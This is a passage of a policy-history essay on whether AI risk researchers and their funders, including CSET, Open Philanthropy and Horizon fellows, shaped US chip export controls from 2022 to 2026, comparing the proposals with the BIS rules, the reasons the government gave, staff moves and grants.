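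Even then, they wanted the restrictions to be narrow. Khan would have refused chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human rights violators and companies working with the military, while "broadly" permitting sales for peaceful commercial use. This was partly because he thought broad controls could do American chip companies severe and irreparable harm by costing them their private Chinese customers. Those buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the country's own industry.

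Continued sales also gave Washington leverage, because a threat to cut off chips works only on a customer who is still being supplied. Under Khan and Flynn's plan, democracies could cut off a Chinese company that used chips for weapons or repression, and China would have nowhere else to buy them.

Khan added a separate proposal for AI chips. Exporters would first report who was buying them, which types and how many. The United States and its allies could then restrict sales to organisations they found to be developing or deploying AI unsafely, unethically or for military purposes. The proposal covered powerful data-centre chips used to train AI systems, but not smartphone chips or ordinary processors. It also included vetting for large purchases of cloud computing.

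### The proposals and the rule side by side

In the table below, the rule's terms on equipment and cloud computing come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. The description of the control on exports for supercomputers comes from Tech Policy Press, which adds that the rule also covers computers containing the restricted chips. The dates for the allies' controls come from *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China*, a guide by the think tank IAPS.

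| Subject | Khan's proposal, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presumption of denial for key machines going to Chinese chip factories | Licence for advanced equipment going to chipmakers in China and Macau | Close |
| Advanced AI chips | Report sales; refuse particular users and uses; otherwise keep selling | Licence for chips above the performance thresholds, with a presumption of denial, for any buyer in China | Same chips, opposite policy for civilian buyers |
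| Chips made abroad | Foreign direct product rule, preferably only where cooperation fails | Foreign direct product rule | Close |
| Supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing organisations | Licence for exports that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer | Close |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases and require licences for some | No control | Rule is weaker |
| Allies | All producing countries act together | United States acts first; Japan announces controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June 2023 | Same partners, different order |
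| Timing | Machines first, chips once China depends on imports | Machines and chips together | Different |

CSET's main contribution on equipment was to explain why the existing controls did so little. Several kinds of lithography machine already needed a licence, but officials reviewed applications case by case and usually approved them, so Khan asked for a presumption of denial. He also pointed out that the December 2020 listing of SMIC set a presumption of denial only for machines "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below. Chipmakers typically use nearly all the machines needed for those chips to make 14-nanometre chips as well, so the tougher standard applied to almost nothing. McCaul and Rubio had asked for a different remedy. An official who wanted a stricter equipment rule would have found Khan's analysis useful regardless of their views on AI.

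The mismatch on finished chips matters much more than a difference over one item in a list, because the chip ban was the part of the rule that most immediately affected Chinese companies that wanted to train large models in late 2022. Khan's plan would have let civilian companies keep buying Nvidia's best chips, with the sales reported to the US government, but the rule effectively stopped them. Crediting CSET with the whole package means crediting it with a measure that its own analysts had warned could badly damage the American chip industry.

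Changing one assumption is enough to get from Khan's plan to the rule. Khan assumed that governments could tell civilian buyers from military ones well enough to treat them differently. McCaul and Cotton had rejected that assumption in their letter of April 2021, and if they were right, there were no safe civilian sales to protect. Restricting chipmaking machines along with chips also partly addresses the worry about Chinese substitutes, because Chinese factories would struggle to make substitutes without the machines, but it does not address American companies' lost revenue.

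The 2022 controls partly matched Khan's proposal for working with allies. He wrote that governments should apply controls together, and only to things China could not make for itself, or not apply them at all. He had in mind the satellite industry, where foreign companies began serving customers that US controls had barred American companies from serving. In 2022 the United States acted first, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment controls seven and eight months later. But Khan did allow for the United States to act alone on AI chips, and he described the foreign direct product rule as the simplest and most powerful way to do it.

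### Which of the papers were about AI risk?

Most of the argument for withholding chipmaking machines concerns security, repression and trade, not AI catastrophe. Khan and Flynn list AI among the technologies that depend on advanced chips, alongside 5G, autonomous drones and surveillance tools. They wanted to limit China's weapons, its repression and its ability to act without fear of losing its chip supply. They also worried that subsidised Chinese factories would take business from American, Taiwanese and South Korean ones. Khan repeated these concerns in 2021 and added one about the security of America's own supply. The country had no leading-edge factory that made chips for other companies, so its chip designers and armed forces depended on foreign factories.

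Hwang's paper is instead about surveillance, unemployment, the market power of large technology companies and conflict between the United States and China. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is closer to AI risk researchers' concerns, but its passage on hardware deals with misuse and with the balance between attackers and defenders, especially in cybersecurity. It doesn't suggest that a powerful AI system might itself escape human control.

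The clearest AI safety argument in the CSET papers is in Khan's proposal on AI chips. He feared a "race to the bottom", in which developers neglect the safety of advanced systems for fear of falling behind. In the notes to that passage he cited Allan Dafoe, Jeffrey Ding and Ben Garfinkel, who wrote about AI, strategy and security. Ideas from AI governance research had therefore reached a policy paper on export controls 21 months before the rule. But the passage is one box in a report of nearly forty pages, and Khan's worked example was the military threat of a foreign government using AI to find security flaws for cyberattacks.

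A policy paper's arguments are not always its author's reasons for writing it. An analyst who feared an AI catastrophe would have had good reason to discuss hypersonic weapons when trying to persuade a defence official in 2020, and an analyst without that fear could have written the same pages. We therefore can't tell from the papers whether Khan and Flynn were motivated by AI risk, and so whether to count them as AI risk researchers when assigning credit for the controls. But a reader could accept their case for withholding chipmaking machines without believing anything unusual about AI.

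### What the resemblance can prove

Much of what Khan's plan shares with the rule gives no reason to suspect copying, though an odd mistake found in both would. Anyone who wanted to stop China making advanced chips, and who looked up where the machines came from, would have arrived at the same three countries. NSCAI was studying the industry at the same time. The general theory was also available to any official who read academic journals, since Khan cited a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how governments exploit central positions in international networks.

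The argument for restricting chipmaking equipment is also much older than AI policy. Khan cited a 1986 CIA assessment, in which the agency estimated that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. The agency thought the Soviet chip industry, already eight or nine years behind, would have fallen another decade behind without Western technology. BIS officials could have drawn the same conclusion from the US government's own records.

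In some cases the government had already acted. The Netherlands decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, after pressure from the Trump administration. The earliest CSET export-control paper listed in *Why AI Chips Matter* dates from December 2019, and Khan and Flynn later praised the Dutch decision as a start on their approach. Khan took his proposal for chips made abroad from the 2020 Huawei rule, and BIS had been listing supercomputing centres since 2015. The analysts and the drafters of the 2022 rule could have drawn separately on these three precedents.

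Khan's notes on AI chips contain the best candidate for a distinctive detail shared with the 2022 rule. He observed that only clusters of data-centre chips were powerful enough to train advanced AI systems, and suggested a performance threshold that only those chips would meet. The 2022 rule also used a performance threshold, and it added a minimum link speed, which selected chips suited to working in large clusters. Nothing in the letters from McCaul and his colleagues resembles the rule as closely.

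Still, the match is only moderate evidence of influence. The US government had restricted computers by performance before, and concern about supercomputers could have led it to the same test. Khan's note gives no figure and no test of link speed. He also offered a different threshold, based on transistor structure.

Differences between the texts are also weak evidence against influence. Officials could have relied on Khan's account of the supply chain while rejecting his advice about civilian sales. The authors could also have changed their minds in the 21 months before the rule.

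The 2022 rule restricted sales of AI chips to every company in China, which neither CSET nor the two senior Republicans had proposed. McCaul and Cotton wanted restrictions on design software and chip manufacturing that covered every company in China. Khan singled out the chips used to train AI, but wanted to keep selling them to most Chinese buyers. Somebody combined the legislators' scope with Khan's choice of chips between April 2021 and October 2022, but it is not clear from the published proposals who it was.

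## The reasons the US government gave in its export rules

BIS publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and explains each one in a preamble. In the preamble to the 2022 controls, BIS gave China's weapons, its armed forces and its surveillance of its own people as the official reasons, but didn't name whoever decided to restrict AI chip sales to every company in China. BIS didn't begin to cite what non-experts might do with powerful AI until December 2024, more than two years later.

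The table below lists the reasons the government gave for each of the main rules. For the Diffusion Rule, it lists the dangers that BIS and the White House described when announcing the rule.

| Reason | Oct 2022 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | Diffusion Rule, Jan 2025 | H200 rule, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military modernisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
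| Supercomputing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Surveillance and human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI capability | As a means to military and surveillance ends | Frontier models | Advanced models | Powerful models | US leadership in AI |
| Misuse by non-experts or malicious actors | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control over AI | No | No | No | No | No |

### Weapons, supercomputers and surveillance in 2022

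According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China's armed forces were using advanced chips and supercomputers to make faster decisions, plan logistics and run autonomous systems for work such as radar and jamming. Chinese weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. The Chinese state was also tracking its citizens "without regard for basic human rights", using AI tools that depend on fast processing.

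In this account, BIS treated AI mainly as a way to make an army or a police force more effective. It noted that China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests. It did not suggest that an AI system might be dangerous regardless of who owned it.

BIS presented the rule as a continuation of the earlier campaign against Chinese supercomputing. It tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021, and repeated its original reasons for listing 16 of them, including the supercomputing centres listed in 2015 and the seven organisations listed in April 2021. It also required a licence to send certain advanced chip designs out of China for manufacture, because Chinese-designed chips had supported the military before. McCaul and Cotton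 had asked for something similar 18 months earlier. This supports the view that the 2022 controls grew out of existing policy, though any agency has a reason to describe a large change as a continuation of what it was already doing.

The preamble also helps explain why BIS restricted sales to civilian companies, which Khan had wanted to continue. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for military use. It therefore required licences for some work by Americans on advanced Chinese chipmaking, even when those Americans could not determine the final use. McCaul and Cotton had based their letter on the same assumption about military-civil fusion, and BIS could adopt it without holding any view about AI catastrophe.

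BIS defended the equipment controls mainly by pointing to nuclear weapons. It quoted a US intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and said that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be against American interests. It was more lenient towards factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and judged applications to supply them case by case. A year later, BIS said it had targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed but China did not make. Khan had also wanted to restrict only what China could not make. But anyone planning an embargo would think of this, since banning goods the target already makes achieves little.

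A public commenter on the rule pointed out a weakness in the military explanation, citing research that China's military systems mostly run on older, less sophisticated chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did. If only a few military systems need such chips, a ban that covers every civilian buyer needs further justification. BIS's justification was that military and civilian buyers are hard to tell apart. It also said the rule was consistent with the policy of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had said that staying only a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to deny chips to civilian companies as well.

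### What the law allowed BIS to say

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the purposes for which the United States may restrict exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted several of them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The government may restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms American security. It may also restrict exports to further US foreign policy, which includes protecting human rights. The Act specifically mentions the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

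The reasons BIS gave in 2022 fit these purposes closely. An official who supported the chip controls because he feared an AI catastrophe would still have had to defend them under the Act, and he could easily have done so by citing nuclear weapons and repression. The preamble would therefore have looked much the same whether or not anyone involved was worried about AI risk, so the fact that it doesn't mention AI risk is weak evidence about motives. Those have to be inferred from what the participants have said since.

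But the Act did not forbid BIS from mentioning AI risk. An AI catastrophe would plainly harm national security, and BIS later cited the misuse of AI under the same law. By October 2023 the White House was about to issue its own order on AI, so officials had less reason to avoid the subject. BIS still gave only military and human rights reasons that month, which is slightly better evidence that AI risk was not its main concern.

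### How BIS decided which chips to restrict

The technical part of the 2022 rule gives a clearer idea of what its drafters wanted to stop. To be covered, a chip needed fast links and a score of at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power that BIS had devised for the rule.

The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits (binary digits) of the numbers it works on. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work to process, so each operation on them adds more to the score. BIS gave two examples that score 4,800: 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip could work at several lengths, its highest score counted.

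Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, 4 percent above the threshold. The chip's link speed is 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other threshold. It looks very much as though BIS chose the two figures to catch that chip.

The A800 had the same score, but its slower links kept it below the other threshold, so it needed no licence.

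| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed, gigabytes a second | 600 | 400 |
| Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Yes | No |
| Licence for China under the 2023 rule | Yes | Yes |

When BIS wrote the rule, it already had a measure of computing power called "adjusted peak performance", which adds up the processing speed of many chips working together. Some computers needed a licence if they exceeded a limit on this measure. An official concerned only with supercomputers could have started from it, but BIS wrote a new test for single chips. The definitions count "artificial neurons" and circuits with "modifiable weights" among the things that do the processing. These terms come from neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. The definitions also cover experimental designs, such as chips that compute with light.

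So although the preamble discusses supercomputers and AI about equally, whoever drafted the test had AI hardware specifically in mind. Concern about supercomputers alone is therefore less likely to have produced the rule. The test also fits Khan's suggestion of a performance threshold for chips that train AI. But an official who wanted to slow down China's military use of AI would have chosen the same chips as one who feared an AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from the test which of them wrote it.

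### October 2023: closing the gap and naming frontier AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the 2022 rule into effect before asking for public comments. It later said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS received 43 relevant comments and answered those on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

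By then BIS had learned that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models as those it had restricted. Its new thresholds kept the score of 4,800 but had no test of link speed, so the A800 now needed a licence. (In reply to one comment, BIS said it was keeping the link-speed test. The thresholds it described later in the same document contain no such test.)

Removing the link-speed test would have left another way round the rule. Three chips scoring 1,700 each have more processing power between them than an A100, but each is far below 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the area of the chip. A small chip with a modest score has a high density, and BIS could restrict it on that basis. The new thresholds divided chips into two tiers:

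| Tier | Processing score | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS instead of applying for a licence |

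Sellers could not use the notification route for military buyers, and for other buyers they had to wait up to 25 days while BIS and other agencies decided whether to object. BIS exempted chips that scored below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It usually expected to approve sales to those countries unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another country under the strictest policy.

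BIS was now much more explicit about AI. It began its explanation of the new thresholds with the aim of making sure that chips for AI training were controlled. It included the lower tier because a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use chips in that tier to train large AI systems. It also wrote that "frontier" AI was particularly worrying, such as large "dual-use" foundation models (general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses).

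This is the earliest chip rule in which BIS used the vocabulary of AI risk researchers, but it made the same case as before. BIS worried that the models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations, guide hypersonic missiles and carry out cyberattacks. Any official who read about AI policy in 2023 would have come across the word "frontier". Its appearance in the rule suggests that researchers had influenced how officials talked about AI, which is a much smaller effect than persuading them to restrict a chip.

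BIS came closest to a broader argument in its reply to a member of the public who had praised the 2022 rule and written that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world. BIS replied only "BIS agrees," which was probably little more than politeness to a supporter.

BIS said it had worked closely with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on the new definition of the score. BIS uses such committees to consult industry, and it said it had also consulted them before the 2022 rule. The chip industry therefore had a documented part in defining the 2023 thresholds. But industry engineers could explain how to measure a chip without wanting it restricted, so their help doesn't show who wanted the controls.

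BIS issued a separate rule on chipmaking equipment the same day. The agency gave similar reasons for this rule, and added that the equipment could help China make the chips needed for advanced AI systems, autonomous weapons and cyberweapons.

### December 2024: memory chips and non-experts

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. It also added controls on chipmaking equipment, including some that other countries make with American technology. Most of BIS's explanation concerned China's plan to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry and a world-class military by 2049. BIS said the memory chips mattered because advanced AI models and supercomputers need them.

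However, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a new reason for the memory controls. It said AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. AI risk researchers had been warning about misuse since at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out.

The argument about non-experts is an odd reason for a rule denying memory chips to China. Restricting those chips would help only if Chinese developers might otherwise build a model that gave non-experts this ability, and those people could get access to the model. That is possible, but BIS did not explain it.

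A likely explanation is that BIS borrowed the wording from Biden's 2023 order. The order defined the models it covered partly by three dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. BIS named the first two in very similar language but replaced the third with mass surveillance, which it had been citing since 2022.

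If that is where the wording came from, researchers who influenced the order also had some indirect influence on how BIS justified the memory controls. That would not show that they influenced the decision to impose the controls, because BIS had sufficient military reasons to do so. The omission is also more informative than the one in 2022, because by December 2024 BIS could have taken a reference to loss of human control from an official document and did not.

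### The Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Until then the chip rules had restricted hardware and the software and technology for making it. The new rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it again.

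The Diffusion Rule's control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold that Biden's order had set for reporting. Limits on chip speed and thresholds for training compute had until then belonged to separate policies, but BIS used both in this export rule. The shared number is good evidence that BIS drew on AI regulation, since nothing in the history of export controls would have led it to 10^26. If AI risk researchers helped choose that number for the order, they indirectly affected this rule too.

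The official reasons also moved closer to the researchers' concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its announcement that AI was giving "everyday people" access to tools that used to require special skills. It said that as the models improved, malicious actors would be able to use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described similar dangers from powerful AI "in the wrong hands" and said some hostile countries were already using AI in these ways.

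Preventing misuse was only one of the aims, and it doesn't fully explain the control on weights. BIS restricted only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. If its main worry had been that amateurs might use AI to make weapons, open-weight models would have been at least as much of a problem, because anyone can download them. A control on closed models makes more sense as a way to stop foreign governments and companies from obtaining the best American systems. The White House also wanted AI around the world to run on American technology, a commercial and strategic aim.

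Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's briefing, described the Diffusion Rule as the product of a broad process involving many agencies. Several departments may therefore have contributed reasons, and an argument's presence in the announcement does not show how much it mattered to the final decision. The Diffusion Rule still shows clearer signs of ideas from AI risk research than any other chip rule. But BIS wrote it more than two years after the first controls, when much of Washington was discussing AI risk, so it is very weak evidence of why the government adopted those controls in October 2022.

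Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Before then, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised to formally withdraw and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on model weights therefore had almost no practical effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a much more ordinary reason for another rule from the last days of the Biden administration, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025. It said that chip factories, and companies that package and test chips, had asked for clearer procedures for checking that they were following the existing rules. BIS attributed this change partly to the companies it regulated, as it had with the new formula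 of 2023.

### January 2026: selling chips to protect American leadership

A year later, the Trump administration gave nearly the opposite argument for selling advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it was moving Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review to protect American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said in a BIS statement (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's preamble did not mention weapons of mass destruction, surveillance or the misuse of AI.

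The new limits were far above the old ones. A chip could qualify for the easier policy if it scored below 21,000, more than four times the A100's score, and its memory could move less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second. The policy applied only to chips exported from the United States. BIS still presumed that it would refuse a sale to China from a third country.

Besides the laboratory tests, BIS required sellers to show that exports would not delay orders from American customers. Sellers could ship at most half as many units of a given chip to China and Macau as they sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to check their own customers, and sellers had to list any users in China and certain other countries who would have remote access to the chips.

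Most of these conditions protect American supply or help BIS verify what it has approved. BIS said they would also prevent China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. BIS was therefore still treating AI as a contest between the two countries, as it had in 2022, but it had changed its position on whether selling chips helped or harmed the United States.

BIS relied on the 2018 Act and cited national security for both policies, so the preambles are a poor guide to what persuades an administration. They are more useful for showing which arguments it is willing to make in public. Within a year of the Diffusion Rule, those arguments no longer included AI misuse.

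Without explaining why, BIS had also changed its position on whether it could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under the January 2026 rule, a seller could satisfy BIS on this point by certifying, with supporting information, that a sale did not break the rules on military users. This approach is closer to Khan's 2021 proposal than the 2022 controls were.

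## Careers and funding between research institutes and government

Four people, including Saif Khan, went from CSET to the Biden White House. The 2022 controls partly matched Khan's plan for chip exports. Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET's work. These links gave AI risk researchers and their funder an opportunity to influence the controls, but are weak evidence that anyone used it. Three of the four had worked on security before CSET existed and could easily have come to support the controls without it. Khan, the exception, had been a company lawyer.

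### Who moved where

The dates in the table come mainly from *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. The Institute for Progress' *Saif Khan* lists his government posts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) covers Ben Buchanan and gives the dates of Matheny's time in the White House.

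| Name | Earlier career | CSET or NSCAI | Government posts from 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation | Founding director of CSET; member of NSCAI | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | President of RAND, a research organisation, from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon speechwriter, 2013–15; National Security Council, 2015–17; Brookings Institution, 2017–19 | Senior fellow at CSET, 2019–21 | National Security Council, 2021–25 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company |
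| Saif Khan | Intellectual property lawyer at technology companies | Research fellow at CSET | National Security Council; House committee on China; adviser to the commerce secretary | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity scholar at Georgetown | Director of CSET's CyberAI project | White House, on leave from Georgetown | – |
| Chris McGuire | Career official | Led research at NSCAI | National Security Council, 2022–24 | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank |

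Matheny left the White House about four months before BIS issued the 2022 controls, so he was not there for the final decision, though he may have worked on earlier stages. He was still running RAND in October 2026, when RAND (2026) announced a new chair in Taiwan policy.

Matheny worked in government well before he founded CSET. He co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research and served on its committees on biosecurity and high-performance computing, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He had also worked at Oxford University and the World Bank. CSET lists three White House titles that he held at once in 2021, including coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff. Chhabra later held the same title.

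Chhabra probably matters more for the chip controls, because he "led the development of US policy on export controls" from 2021 to 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He had already served on the Council's staff under President Obama. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* notes that he was also helping to run a Brookings project on China's growing influence while he was at CSET. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Tarun Chhabra* describes him as working closely with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff. With that record, he would have been a natural candidate for the job even if CSET had never opened.

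By February 2026, Chhabra was working at Anthropic and held a fellowship at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he defended the chip controls mainly by arguing that China's military would end up using any commercial technology that helped it. He also said that AI might have transformative capabilities within three years. But he was working for an AI company by then, so the interview is poor evidence of what he believed when he joined CSET or the White House.

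Khan held a visiting post at ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, while serving on the Council. According to ARLIS, he had degrees in physics and law and had worked for companies including Hewlett-Packard. That background would not have made him an obvious choice to advise a president on China. At CSET he wrote about chips full time and testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*.

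Buchanan had published a book on cybersecurity in 2017 and was teaching at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service when CSET opened. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists him among the founding team, along with a former China analyst at the CIA, a former Pentagon cyber official and a judge who had served on the National Security Council. Another member, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy. CSET therefore recruited people from the security agencies as well as sending people to them, and some of the views its staff took into government had probably come from those agencies.

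### How the White House hired Buchanan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow specialists from universities, think tanks and other organisations. The home organisation usually keeps paying their salaries. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so there is no complete public list.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents about Buchanan's hiring that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It reported that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan from CSET into the White House to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for his work there.

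The documents are good evidence that CSET gave Buchanan a route into government, since Matheny, the official who hired him, had been his director. They don't show what Buchanan proposed once he was there, or whether Matheny would have hired someone with different views if Buchanan had been unavailable.

The Washington Examiner also raised a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. An American AI company might well benefit if its Chinese rivals couldn't buy chips. But Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET two years before that funding round, so it can't have made the grant to protect the investment. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred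 his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had attacked this kind of hiring in July 2024 in letters to four agencies, including the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). Biden's 2023 order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House said they had finished the first batch on time after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. In his letter to the Commerce Department, he alleged that large technology companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited press reports about staff supported by Moskovitz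 and by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Cruz had a good point about transparency, because without a list of assignments, outsiders can't work out how many officials came from institutes with a particular funder, or compare them with the rest. But his letter was about the 2023 order and did not mention Buchanan, CSET or the chip controls. He also alleged that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of staff at the National Security Council and two departments, which does not fit Buchanan's case, because the government reimbursed Georgetown. And he treated funders who worry about AI catastrophe and companies that want to keep out competitors as a single interest, although they often want different rules.

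Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that he took instructions from donors, but it doesn't rule out a more ordinary kind of influence, in which a funder supports people whose views it likes, who then take those views into government.

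### The grants

The Washington Examiner counted $97 million from Open Philanthropy to CSET between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's own records total $101.9 million: $55 million over five years awarded in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021, and $38.9 million over three years in August 2021. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, which it said brought its total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Adding that $42 million to the original $55 million gives $97 million, so the newspaper may have left out the $8 million grant.

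Open Philanthropy had promised CSET $63 million by the time Matheny left for the White House. Its August 2021 grant came five months later, so it cannot have helped to form his views or get him the job. CSET also had other donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for the CyberAI programme, which Buchanan directed.

Open Philanthropy later funded Matheny's work at RAND. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for him to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October 2023, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million for a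 centre on technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists $2.5 million in April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre for China studies.

These five gifts total $27 million. All of them came after the October 2022 controls, so they could have affected only later measures. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That month, the government extended the chip controls for the first time and Biden issued his order on AI. As chief executive, Matheny had a reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and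 even if he was right, informing a rule is a much smaller role than causing it. RAND also depends far less on Open Philanthropy than CSET did. It has more than 380 funders, and government agencies are among the main sponsors of its research, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks. It received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. One of its founders and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny was once on its advisory board. The Washington Examiner linked it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members fear an AI catastrophe.

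Two Horizon fellows worked directly on export controls. One, at BIS, studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. The other worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Horizon credits her in its profile with "supporting export controls". But Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, had been demanding stricter controls since 2020. She may have helped the committee do more of what it already wanted, without changing its position.

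Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". It has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and a person close to it told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the case for export controls. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Everyone who had completed a fellowship stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. CSET has had a similar scheme and sponsored one of its former analysts, Ryan Fedasiuk, as an adviser on Chinese technology at the State Department, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*.

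### What Open Philanthropy wanted in 2019

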